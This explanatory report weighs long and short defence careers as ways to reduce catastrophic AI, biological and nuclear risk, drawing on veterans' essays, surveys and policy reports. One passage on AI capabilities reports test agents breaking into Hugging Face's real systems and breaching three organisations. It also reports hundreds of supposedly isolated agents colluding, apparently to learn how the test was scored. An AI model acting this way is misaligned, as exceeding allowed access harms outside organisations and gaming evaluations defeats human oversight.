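# Military and defence personnel and the reduction of catastrophic risks from AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons

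## Who defence personnel are and how the question arose

Defence personnel are members of a country's armed forces, reservists, civilians who work for the defence ministry and its laboratories, and veterans of any of these roles. Some look after nuclear weapons, some study dangerous pathogens, and a growing number buy, test or use artificial intelligence. Their work involves three of the main sources of catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an event that kills people or ruins their lives on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Two fairly new questions are whether defence personnel can make such a catastrophe less likely and whether people who worry about one should join them. Few people have written directly about either.

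Most of those few are American or British, which limits the conclusions they support. Ranks can be compared well enough between countries, but political arrangements differ more, so a finding about the Pentagon may have little bearing on a country where generals govern or a political party controls the army.

### Who is who

Most people in uniform are enlisted members (Britain calls them other ranks, or ratings in the Navy). They operate and repair the equipment, stand guard and do the fighting, and the senior ones, such as sergeants and petty officers, supervise the rest. Officers hold a commission, a formal grant of authority from the head of state, and they plan and command. Officers make up about 18% of the American military, according to *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*, an essay by a US Army lawyer. They need a college degree, and a new officer may immediately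 be in charge of 10 to 35 people. An enlisted recruit needs a high school diploma or its equivalent and a passing score on an aptitude test, which rules out roughly the bottom third. The American services also have warrant officers, who are technical specialists, and a former National Guardsman recommended that route in a comment on the essay.

Reservists serve part-time alongside their civilian lives. In the United States, they typically serve one weekend a month plus two weeks a year, though the commitment tends to grow. They belong either to the reserves, which are part of the federal military, or to the National Guard, which belongs to the individual states unless the federal government mobilises it. Guard units responded at home to the COVID pandemic, extreme weather and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

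Defence civil servants wear no uniform and hold no military rank. They draft policy, manage budgets, negotiate treaties and buy weapons, and they can resign like other civilian employees. Laboratory scientists are often civil servants too. Britain's Porton Down, where government scientists study chemical and biological threats, belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and the US Army runs an infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

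Contractors work for private firms or other outside bodies that sell to the government. This report does not count them as defence personnel, though some cases are awkward to classify. The American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, belong to the Department of Energy, and contractors run them, so a weapons physicist there is not on the Pentagon's payroll. An AI company that licenses a model to a defence ministry is also a contractor. It can decide what to build and whether to sell it, but has no say over whether a country goes to war.

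Veterans are no longer in the military chain of command, but they keep their contacts and reputation. In the United States, they also get a legal preference when they apply for federal jobs.

### What they may decide, and what binds them

The chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass and for which each officer answers. Junior officers have wide discretion in how they carry out a task but almost no say in whether it is done. *EA Reflections on my Military Career* (2025) describes Tom Gardiner's experience as a junior officer in Britain's Royal Navy. As Officer of the Watch, he drove the ship and reported directly to the captain. He chose how to steer clear of other vessels, and the helmsman and lookout turned to him whenever something went wrong. A bad decision could have sunk the ship. But the captain had approved the plan, the fleet had sent the captain there, and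 ministers had decided what the fleet was for.

Specialists often advise on decisions that others make. The Army lawyer deployed to Afghanistan twice and gave legal advice on many strikes. A lawyer in that role can tell a commander that an attack would be unlawful, but the commander decides whether to order it. Service members must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly criminal ones, which leaves many orders that are lawful but that someone considers unwise.

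Another difference from civilian work is that a soldier on active duty can't quit over a policy she objects to, as a civil servant can. The Army lawyer points out that failing to turn up is a federal crime, although prosecutors seldom pursue it unless the absence is long. The military also chooses the person's city, job and supervisor. Still, the Army lawyer could not recall anyone ever telling her "that's an order!", and she found that disagreement was acceptable if an officer raised it in private and used the right titles. She was describing life as an officer on a home base. Junior enlisted members have less freedom, and everyone has less on deployment.

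The chain of command is subject to civilian control, which means that elected or appointed civilians, not officers, decide on policy and the use of force. In the United States, the president commands the armed forces and Congress pays for them. In Britain, the prime minister and the defence secretary direct them and answer to Parliament. Officers give advice and then carry out the decision, even when the government has ignored their advice. The rule stops a general from recklessly starting a war, but also from imposing a safety measure that ministers don't want. Anyone who hopes to reduce risk from inside therefore has to persuade people further up or work within the discretion they allow.

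Nearly everyone on the list, including contractors and veterans, must keep secrets. Governments classify information according to the harm its release would do, and people need a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background investigation, to see it. Even then, they see only what their jobs require. Gardiner writes that he can never share much of his submarine service with friends or family, and that the Navy cleared one story for the press. He mentions a security incident on board but declines to say what it was. Secrecy also limits the evidence, because the public may never hear of a lieutenant who prevented a disaster or nearly caused one.

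### The three dangers

A nuclear war between states with large arsenals would kill tens of millions of people or more through blast, fire and radiation. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, and the resulting famine might kill more people than the bombs. Such a war could start deliberately, after a false alarm, or through a failure in nuclear command and control, which is the system of people, procedures and communications for keeping nuclear weapons safe, authorising their use and launching them.

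The biological danger is a pathogen that spreads easily between people and kills a large share of those who catch it. Such a pathogen could emerge naturally, leak from a laboratory or be released on purpose. Armed forces are involved through biodefence, which includes research, surveillance and medical preparation against attacks or outbreaks. Some of this research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for both protection and attack.

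There is less agreement about what an AI catastrophe would look like. Many researchers fear systems that surpass human abilities, pursue goals nobody chose and resist correction. Others worry more that a small group could use such systems to build weapons or seize control of a state. A risk specific to armed forces is that commanders come to rely on machine judgements they have no time to check.

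How soon any of this could happen depends on how capable AI systems are, and by the autumn of 2026 they were capable enough to do damage nobody had asked for. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours, a limit Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined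 the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

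### How the question came to be asked

Soldiers and defence scientists have argued about nuclear danger since 1945. The narrower question of whether someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk should take a defence job came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on these ideas, emphasised career capital. *Career capital*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists its parts as skills, connections, credentials and "runway", which is roughly the savings that let someone afford a risky move. Military service looks better under 80,000 Hours' early advice, which told people unsure of their path to build capital that would be useful almost anywhere, than under its later advice, which put more weight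 on what the highest-impact jobs require.

The Army lawyer's essay applied this idea to the armed forces. She signed it only "Molly", but she is almost certainly Molly Kovite, since the details fit the biography on Coefficient Giving's staff page *Molly Kovite*. Kovite is a former Army judge advocate, still a reservist, who joined Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, in January 2021 and is now its general counsel. She became an officer on 4 July 2011 and last served on active duty in 2017. The essay most probably dates from 2022. In it, she argued that a military career was unlikely to be the best choice for almost any of her readers, but that a few years of service could be an excellent one. She wrote about what service does for the person who serves, and whether it helps to prevent nuclear war or pandemics was at most a background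 question.

John Fogle, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, set up a group around the idea called High Impact Defense, or HI-DEF. It described itself as a "fledgling group" and was open to past, present and prospective defence personnel, military or civilian. Its initial goal was to help American service members, including those leaving or already out of the service, learn about senior national posts and careers relevant to existential risk. It referred them to the 80,000 Hours career guide and gave them Fogle's address. Fogle eventually ran short of time and handed the group to a British lieutenant who was moving to the Reserves and had taken a job in AI security. This was very probably Gardiner, whose rank and later work match. The new head then asked the movement which of several purposes HI-DEF should serve.

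Gardiner published his own essay on 10 April 2025, four years after he became an officer and some months before he meant to leave. He had discovered effective altruism as a chemistry student. He joined the Navy as part of a plan to do good, when the first COVID lockdown had left him with few other offers. He trained on frigates, served on an attack submarine and then ran an admiral's office. He has since left the Navy and now manages operations in AI security.

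This community is tiny, while the United States alone has well over a million people on active duty. Kovite belonged to a LinkedIn group of 11 effective altruists with a military background. She guessed that fewer than ten people in the community knew both how military decisions are made in practice and the academic research on them. When Gardiner wrote, hers was the only other post on the subject that he had seen on the forum, and he told readers that they were very unlikely to meet a colleague in uniform who had heard of effective altruism.

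The essays are testimony from a handful of people who chose to write, and neither of the two main authors did the jobs that matter most here. Kovite was a lawyer, and Gardiner, though he spent a lot of time under water, never went on a patrol with nuclear missiles aboard. They are good sources on what service is like and what people take away from it. Whether defence personnel have made the world safer is better judged by the conduct of officers, scientists and officials, most of whom never thought of their work in those terms.

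Three views have come out of the argument:

- People who take catastrophic risks seriously should build careers inside defence institutions, a path that 80,000 Hours has examined in its review of national security careers, because somebody will hold the posts that matter and it had better be somebody careful.
- They should serve for a few years at most, then take the skills, contacts and credentials to civilian work where they can do more.
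- They should keep the military out of these problems as far as possible, because its involvement brings secrecy, new weapons and rivals who arm in reply.

The long-career and short-career camps disagree mainly about influence. They differ on how many years it takes an officer or official to reach a post that affects nuclear, biological or AI policy, and on how much she changes there compared with whoever would otherwise have had the job. This difference is her counterfactual impact, and the chain of command gives some reason to expect it to be small. The camps also disagree about how useful a lieutenant's knowledge is to an employer outside defence. Critics disagree with both camps about what the institutions do. If a biodefence programme leads other states to suspect a weapons programme and start one of their own, a conscientious person who makes the biodefence programme run better may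 be adding to the danger.

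## The case for working on these risks from inside defence institutions

Some decisions about catastrophic risk belong to governments, mostly to their defence ministries. Officials, rather than AI companies or think tanks, decide what tests a targeting system must pass before a soldier uses it, and whether software gets any part in nuclear command and control. They often do this by approving a draft that somebody fairly junior wrote. People who favour a long defence career want whoever writes that draft to understand the risks.

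### Why catastrophic AI risk is a defence matter

Defence institutions have dealt with the risks of nuclear war and biological attack for decades. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued for adding AI to those risks in the CNAS report *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They thought the public debate had split between people worried about bias and discrimination and people worried about human extinction, and that officials could easily miss the dangers in between as a result.

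One way to identify catastrophic risks is to sort crises by the response they require from a state. Emergencies and disasters require local and regional responses. A catastrophe kills many people or wrecks the economy, and it requires a response from the highest levels of government, which at first can't manage it or manage it badly. An existential event overwhelms every state. By this definition, AI could contribute to several catastrophes that the US government already plans for, including a biological attack, a financial meltdown and an accidental exchange of weapons after a command system fails.

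Drexel and Withers then described what makes such outcomes more likely. AI may give people dangerous new abilities, or it may fail technically. Operators may trust it too much once it is part of a complicated system, or lose the skill to work without it. Competition may lead the companies developing it to neglect safety. They expected the worst results from combinations of these. A defence ministry has the most control over how AI enters its own systems, since nobody else can install a model in a missile-warning centre. Drexel and Withers therefore wanted the Pentagon and other departments to study the risks of using AI in nuclear command, biosecurity and similar fields. They also asked for better testing, plans for accidents abroad and international agreements. They considered AI indispensable and warned security staff against neglecting it by dwelling on worst cases, and they did not ask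 anyone to slow down.

Parts of Drexel and Withers's 2024 analysis are now out of date. They judged that AI did not yet change existing catastrophic risks much in any one field, which is hard to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a newer report for a similar audience, describes AI as already changing how global risks emerge and spread. Drexel and Withers also thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because of the Communist Party's haste, its poor record in crises and its censorship of accidents. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at American companies, although censorship would hide Chinese ones.

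The argument, which was made from outside the Pentagon at a think tank, shows that the Pentagon should attend to these risks, but not that someone worried about them should work there. To decide that, one needs to know what an insider can do.

### Buying

The most obvious way for defence personnel to influence these risks is through spending. In the United States, a major or lieutenant colonel on a headquarters staff, or a civilian of similar standing, typically writes down what a new system must do. A programme manager then runs the purchase. On a large programme, the manager is usually a colonel or a civilian at GS-15, the top of the ordinary civil service scale. A contracting officer, often a civilian a few grades lower, has the legal authority to sign the contract.

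Suppose a major writes a requirement that an AI model keep a record of its actions and stop when the operator tells it to. The company builds both features because the contract makes payment depend on them. If maintaining one version of the model is cheaper than maintaining two, the company's civilian customers get the features as well. Extending them to civilian customers would do the most good, but it is also the least certain step.

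Defence institutions have plenty of money. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts US spending on autonomous military applications at about $11 billion in 2024, a figure that draws on a budget request. By comparison, the civilian centre that tests advanced models for the US government runs on about $15 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

But a large budget gives less control over a product with many other buyers. In ChinaTalk's *Can AI Beat the Pentagon’s Bureaucracy?*, Garrett Berntsen, a former Pentagon official who now works for the contractor Accenture Federal Services, compares AI with the U-2 spy plane. The government secretly funded the U-2 and worked closely with industry on it, whereas much of AI comes from the commercial market. *The US AI policy landscape* acknowledges in a note that federal buying power may matter less in AI than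 in other industries. A company with hundreds of millions of users has less reason than an aircraft maker with one customer to redesign its product at a buyer's request, even for a contract the size of xAI's 2025 deal with the US military, which *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* puts at $200 million.

Companies that sell to defence institutions also try to influence the requirements that officers draft. Scale AI's job advertisement *National Security Policy, Senior Manager* asks for someone to help shape defence programmes, including their funding and requirements, "in support of growing our business".

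Contracts can include safety terms. OpenAI said its agreements with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company may also run its own safety software and station engineers with the customer, according to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post from inside OpenAI. However, OpenAI presents these limits as its own principles, so they are better evidence that a seller can insist on safety than that a buyer will.

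### Testing before use

Engineers and mid-ranking officers run the trials of a new system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sits above them. The director is a civilian whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires realistic testing and designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most weapons that would pick and attack targets on their own, though the directive exempts some defensive systems. Steve Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, said in a talk, *National Security & Defense* (2025), that such systems use autonomy because a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has to act faster than a person can,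 in a situation its designers can define closely.

A tester lowers risk by finding a failure and reporting it to somebody who can withhold approval or restrict the system's use. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, wants the Pentagon to approve each model for particular jobs rather than declare it safe for all government use. A near miss in spring 2026 supports his proposal. American forces almost boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The account comes from the Pentagon, as reported in *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist interviewed for the article, said that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help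 write the report. The chatbot was not designed for targeting, and under job-by-job approval the analyst would have needed permission to use it that way.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. In its foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that the government still lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, partly fills this gap with voluntary testing under an executive order of June 2026. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls for mandatory testing in Britain, where the government is putting more than $6.6 billion into autonomous systems by 2030. An official who got that rule adopted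 would have done something no outsider could do alone.

### Watching for misuse by others

An intelligence analyst, who may be a sergeant, a lieutenant or a mid-grade civilian, might notice a foreign group stealing an AI model or using it to design a pathogen. The analyst's agency could then ask other parts of government to disrupt the group, or warn the AI company so that it could close the group's accounts. National security staff worry about misuse by adversaries more than any other AI danger, and 72% of the survey's respondents ranked it among their top three threats.

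Yet companies see a good deal of misuse before any government does, because it happens on their computers. In September 2026 Anthropic described attempts to misuse its Claude models that it had tracked over eight months, according to Insider.gr's *Anthropic*. The company found a weapons group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It also found state-funded researchers trying to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immunity, in work meant for a military research institute. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, but the platform the researchers were using passed them to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

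That last detail is a good argument for working on these risks from inside a defence institution. Anthropic can monitor its own customers but can see little of what they do with another company's model. An intelligence agency has a better chance of tracking them across companies.

### Writing the rules

Mid-level staff perhaps have their best chance of lasting influence when they draft directives and doctrine. In the Pentagon, this work falls to civilians in the policy office and officers from major to colonel. Other offices amend the text and a senior official signs it, and then engineers, trainers and commanders have to work from it for years. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, was a civilian in the Pentagon when he led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012. Few papers from outside have had as much effect on how the American military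 discusses these weapons.

The directive also shows the limits of what wording can do. "Appropriate" human judgment may mean that a person studies each target or that a person switches the weapon on. Everyone who later applies the phrase has some room to interpret it, including people who care less about the risk than the people who drafted the directive did.

### Advising ministers

Generals and top civil servants formally advise ministers and defence secretaries. In the United States, the most senior military adviser is the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a four-star officer. Ministers and defence secretaries also rely on the people who run their offices and decide what information reaches them and in what form. Some of these staff are much more junior. An adviser lowers risk by making sure the minister hears about a danger, along with a safer option, while there is still time to choose it.

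Shanahan and Reiner note that American policy has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, even as the armed forces add AI to the systems that detect and assess an attack. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. An adviser is therefore unlikely to have to argue for that principle, and more likely to have to explain that a modest-sounding improvement to the warning system would leave the president with very little to decide.

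Already working inside a defence institution matters a lot in a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that American hiring and clearance procedures can't bring in outside AI experts quickly enough for a national security emergency. An expert who applies only after the emergency begins may not get clearance until it is over.

### Knowing how people will follow a rule

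Sergeants and junior officers know things that the people who draft policy often don't. Kovite gives the example of ammunition in *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*. The Army has strict rules for unused rounds because ammunition is hazardous to move and store, and because it wants to know where every round is. Soldiers at a firing range have to count the rounds, put them back in their boxes, tape the boxes shut and fill in forms. If this is a lot of trouble, Kovite writes, the unit shoots everything it has left.

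The Army has used up the ammunition for no purpose, but an official who checked only the paperwork would see no problem, because there is nothing left to store, transport or lose. A sergeant could have predicted this waste, which a policy analyst probably would have missed. If the sergeant tells the drafter in time, the drafter can write a simpler rule that soldiers will follow as intended.

In the equivalent case for AI, a directive may require a person to approve every target, and the forms may show that a person did. Someone who has worked in an operations room knows that this check can become a formality when the recommendations arrive quickly and are usually right. Of the 42 nuclear and weapons-of-mass-destruction specialists who answered extra questions in the survey, 62% put over-reliance on AI under time pressure among their top three risks for nuclear weapon systems. War on the Rocks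 mentions an allegation that an American strike in the Iran war hit a school because of outdated data, after an algorithm had reportedly identified the target and the people checking it had missed the error.

Kovite's other example is a story Scharre often tells in reply to people who would make autonomous weapons safe by programming them to obey the laws of war. In Afghanistan, the Taliban sent a girl of five or six to scout his sniper team's position. The law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody considered it. Kovite admits that experience may help less with long-term dangers unlike any in the past. She expects it to be most useful in crisis planning, when somebody has to say how the American military will really react.

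### What 80,000 Hours tells applicants

*AI safety in national security*, a career review published on the 80,000 Hours blog in November 2026, recommends this career path with heavy caveats. The reviewers consider military and intelligence uses of AI to be among the most consequential and possibly the most dangerous. They think few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI, so someone who does could reduce some of the worst risks.

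Proponents of working on these risks from inside defence institutions cite three benefits. Government spending influences what AI companies build, so insiders can push for or against particular safety features. The US government also has the resources and power to defend against AI risks from other actors, which makes it one of the best places to work on stopping misuse. And the work can be satisfying, especially for people who want to serve their country.

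This work has serious drawbacks. Entry is slow and much of the work is classified. The reviewers see a real risk of doing harm, including by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. Most jobs are in or near Washington, and many restrict how employees live and express themselves. An employee may also have no colleagues motivated mainly by AI safety.

Most US government roles require citizenship, and many require a security clearance. Applicants need to live near Washington or one of their agency's regional hubs. Many roles need less technical skill than people expect, and getting on with colleagues, writing clearly and briefing busy people often matter more. Applicants also have to be comfortable working alongside the military and serving American interests in particular. The second condition would exclude some people who came to the subject because they care about everyone equally.

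The lack of like-minded colleagues may matter more than it first appears, because military life can change what people value. Kovite says that in the Army she came to see beauty in hierarchy and nationalism, which she had once found repellent. She says she added to her values and lost none, and there is no reason to doubt her. But someone who plans to spend 20 years working up to an influential post should ask whether they will still want the same things when they get there.

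### What has to be true for this to work

Insiders need some discretion to reduce these risks, and the evidence that they have it is mixed. Someone has to draft each requirement and directive, and vague wording leaves choices to people lower down. But Richard Danzig, who was President Clinton's navy secretary, described the defence establishment as content to be "reactive and passive" about AI in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Important contract terms can also become political disputes far above the contracting officer's level, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The best evidence would be successive drafts of the same directive, showing who proposed each safety clause and who removed it, but ministries seldom publish them.

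She also needs to do better than whoever would otherwise have the job. Supporters have a strong argument that her knowledge would help her do so. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government. Jim Mitre, who helped the Pentagon set up its central AI office, says in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that many security staff don't know enough about where AI may be going, while worried technologists don't know enough about security. Survey respondents complained of senior officials without technical expertise who depend on what companies tell them.

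The point about concern is weaker. Of the respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. They aren't typical officials, since over 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The survey was also paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI danger. Still, the respondents are the kind of people who compete for these posts, so the candidate a newcomer displaces may have been worried too. Her counterfactual impact would then have to come from what she knows or her willingness to act.

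Kovite says that her role as a legal adviser on strikes was always to minimise harm, and that people who accept the argument "it's better that you're in that position than someone else" will have fewer moral difficulties with the military. But the rules of engagement were already very strict when she deployed, and another lawyer would have had to follow them too. Military postings could provide better evidence of how much the individual matters, because officers change jobs every few years for reasons that have little to do with policy. A researcher with access to the files could compare what successive holders of one post approved, delayed or rejected.

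People outside defence institutions can also have some of this influence. Sella Nevo works at RAND, a research organisation outside the Pentagon, and his work on protecting AI models from theft set a security standard that many leading AI companies now use, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, now leads national security initiatives at OpenAI. The claim that only insiders have influence is much stronger for targeting rules and nuclear command than for the security of commercial models.

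Finally, the institution has to reward caution, or at least not punish it. Kelly described the American military in 2025 as adding AI in a "cautious and stepwise manner", and *The US AI policy landscape* calls federal agencies risk-averse. But agencies that avoid risk to themselves may be slow to adopt safety measures as well as weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the risk limits for defence systems back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems and warns that weaker limits for AI would compromise national security. One survey respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office cut by about half, which does not seem to reward careful testing.

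Budgets and staffing for testers are one measure of what the Pentagon values. Promotion records would be a better measure if anyone could match them to officers' decisions, because an ambitious major will want to know whether the last officer who delayed an unsafe system was promoted to colonel.

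## The case for a short period of service followed by civilian work

People who favour a short period of service think the armed forces train young people unusually well and that the training does the most good in civilian work. Their case, unlike the case for a long career inside a defence institution, doesn't depend on how much an insider can change. A lieutenant who never influences a policy may still have spent her time well if, at thirty, she runs a biosecurity charity better than she otherwise would have.

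### What a few years teach

Most employers want applicants who already do similar work. Gardiner had spent his student summers tending bar, so he had no such experience. The armed forces can't require it because hardly anyone outside them does similar work, so they judge applicants on their potential to learn the job. Some roles also attract too few applicants. Gardiner thinks that without the Navy he would have been unemployed in 2020 or in a job that didn't advance his plans.

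He was given responsibility quickly. After eight months of initial training, he spent six months on two frigates learning to take charge of the bridge. On his submarine he took turns as Officer of the Day, answering to the captain for the safety of the boat and crew for 24 hours, which mostly meant making sure that one repair job didn't endanger another. On one of those days, a remote-controlled vehicle briefly made the crew think they were under torpedo attack, mechanical faults twice put lives at risk, and he had a long administrative task to finish by the end of the day. He says he learned to stay calm and give sensible instructions under such pressure.

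Officers also manage people while still in their twenties. They write appraisals, enforce discipline and help with troubles at home. Gardiner recommends giving each responsibility to the most junior person competent to handle it, explaining the aim and letting them choose the method. He used his training when he led logistics for an effective altruism conference in Oxford in 2022. His later job in the office of an admiral with 3,000 staff gave him contacts among senior officers and civil servants. He also paid no rent for four years, which makes it easier to save, and savings are part of career capital.

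Kovite learned about bureaucracy in the Army. In one of her units, soldiers had to take a food-handling course before entering a chili cook-off, and the Army has a regulation, a pamphlet and a manual on laundry. She found that most rules made sense on their own and were at worst an overreaction to a real problem. Officials set a lot of policy through regulations, and she thinks someone who knows how to work within a bureaucracy can get things done there much sooner.

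Kovite's service also gave her credibility, which she calls "overwhelming at times". Another veteran told her that people assume anyone who served knows all about defence and foreign policy. But a former National Guardsman commented that the real advantage in knowledge was slim, just as volunteering for the Peace Corps doesn't necessarily teach anyone development economics, and Kovite agreed. Veterans may therefore be given more credibility on nuclear policy than their knowledge justifies, and they would do well to read a good deal about it before using that credibility.

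Kovite doubts that serving six or eight years is more useful than serving three or four, because people often learn the most in junior jobs. Another effective altruist with military experience told her that part-time service has almost all the same benefits. She is less sure, because she found that the reserves are less prestigious and affect people less.

### How much two accounts can prove

Kovite and Gardiner show that this path can work, but not how often it does. Both finished their training and found the kind of work they wanted, while people who failed or left miserable have less reason to write an essay about it. Gardiner says he also wrote his to show prospective employers the value of his CV. Neither can know what they would have become without serving. Kovite joined at 27 with a law degree and might have become a good general counsel anyway.

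Better evidence comes from Sweden, where the armed forces once conscripted nearly every fit young man and trained about 30% of them to lead others. In *The Making of a Manager*, Grönqvist and Lindqvist (2015) studied men who went through enlistment between 1970 and 1988. Each man took a cognitive test scored from 1 to 9. He needed at least 5 to become a squad officer, and at least 6 plus a good leadership rating to become a platoon officer. The share of men who got officer training jumped at these thresholds, which let Grönqvist and Lindqvist separate the effect of training from that of ability.

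Platoon officers served 12 to 15 months and typically learned to command about 20 men. The training raised their chance of holding a civilian management job between the ages of 30 and 40 by about five percentage points, or roughly 75%, from a base of 6.7%. Squad officer training, which lasted about ten months and prepared men to lead seven or eight others, had no such effect.

A little over a year of the right training can change a career, which supports the case for short service. But Grönqvist and Lindqvist compared officers with privates, not with people who never served. They measured who became a manager, not who managed well, and they couldn't rule out explanations other than better leadership skills. The platoon officers also didn't earn significantly more.

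American evidence on enlisted soldiers suggests that the benefit of service depends on a recruit's civilian alternatives. *Army Service in the All-Volunteer Era* (Greenberg, Gudgeon and colleagues, 2023) linked people who applied to the Army between 1990 and 2011 to their tax records and compared applicants around two cutoffs on the aptitude test. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Is The Army racially egalitarian?* (2022), service raised average earnings by more than $4,000 a year over the 19 years after applying. From the eleventh year on, Black recruits still gained $5,500 to $15,000 a year, while white recruits had no significant gain. One plausible explanation is that service helps people more when their civilian job prospects are poor. Graduates with good offers may therefore gain less than Gardiner did.

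### Why Gardiner turned down a long career

Gardiner was tempted to stay for 20 or 30 years. If all went well, he could have commanded a nuclear-armed submarine in his mid-thirties and then moved into nuclear policy, as Rear Admiral John Gower had done. Gower, who had been Britain's senior military officer for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, met Gardiner at an effective altruism conference in London in 2023 and advised him not to follow the same path.

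Gower told Gardiner that when he first moved to the Ministry of Defence, as an experienced submarine captain, he made the coffee. His knowledge of operations counted for little, and he had to learn policy from scratch. Hard work couldn't guarantee promotion to admiral, because an officer also needs a career manager who assigns the right sequence of posts. Gower put Gardiner's chance of reaching the same post at 20%, even if Gardiner were already commanding a submarine. He advised Gardiner to aim for a submarine command but go no further, and said Gardiner would have an effect far sooner as a civil servant.

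Luck had influenced Gower's own career. He commanded two submarines and briefly ran the second, HMS Trafalgar, aground off Scotland. The Navy then denied him command of a large surface ship, the usual next step for a successful submarine captain, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Obituary*. All his later posts were on land, including one on the naval staff dealing with the nuclear deterrent, and without the grounding he might never have specialised in nuclear policy. He reached his final post in November 2011, 33 years after joining the Navy.

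A short career would have ruled out some of Gower's work. He led the ministry's part in the international effort to remove Syria's chemical weapons, according to the European Leadership Network's *John Gower (1960-2024)*, and nobody is given that role after four years as a lieutenant.

The second-in-command on Gardiner's submarine talked him out of even the first half of Gower's plan. He said that the Navy picks captains for operational skill, and that commanding a nuclear patrol would make Gardiner little better at policy than having been on one as a lieutenant. Gardiner also thought he might leave at 40 and only then discover that he had nothing to contribute to nuclear security. Another 15 years in the Navy would not have helped him much with running a charity's operations either, because submarine captains never raise funds or run hiring rounds. By then he had also dropped an early idea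 of becoming a captain who would refuse to launch.

Kovite also expects civilians to reach influential government posts sooner, because the US Army promotes officers in lockstep and moves outstanding ones up at most a year early. She and Gower argue against a long career in uniform, but the civil service they recommend includes the civilian side of defence ministries, so someone could accept their argument and still spend 30 years at the Ministry of Defence.

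### The arithmetic of a long plan

Gower's 20% estimate applies to someone who already commands a submarine, and a new officer would first have to reach that position. The table compares a naval career aimed at Gower's post with a civil service career in nuclear policy. The 20% is the only figure that comes from someone who knew the system.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new officer goes on to command a submarine | 30% | Illustrative |
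| Chance that a submarine captain reaches Gower's post | 20% | Gower's estimate, reported by Gardiner |
| Years in the post | 3 | Illustrative, close to Gower's own time there |
| Chance that a new civil servant gets into nuclear policy | 50% | Illustrative |
| Years of nuclear policy work for a civil servant who does | 20 | Illustrative |

A new naval officer would have a 6% chance of reaching Gower's post (0.3 × 0.2). With three years in the post for those who reach it, the average would be 0.18 years, or about nine weeks. The civil servant would average ten years of policy work (0.5 × 20). A year in Gower's post would have to do about 56 times as much good as a year of the civil servant's work for the naval plan to be the better choice.

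This estimate undervalues a Navy career. Gower led the ministry's nuclear weapons policy from 2008, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *John Gower*, and he kept working to reduce nuclear risk after he retired. If we assume, for illustration, that an officer who gets that far has 15 useful years instead of three, the average rises to 0.9 years, and each year has to be worth only about 11 of the civil servant's. An admiral who briefs ministers might well be worth 11 mid-ranking officials, so on these numbers the long plan is risky but not absurd.

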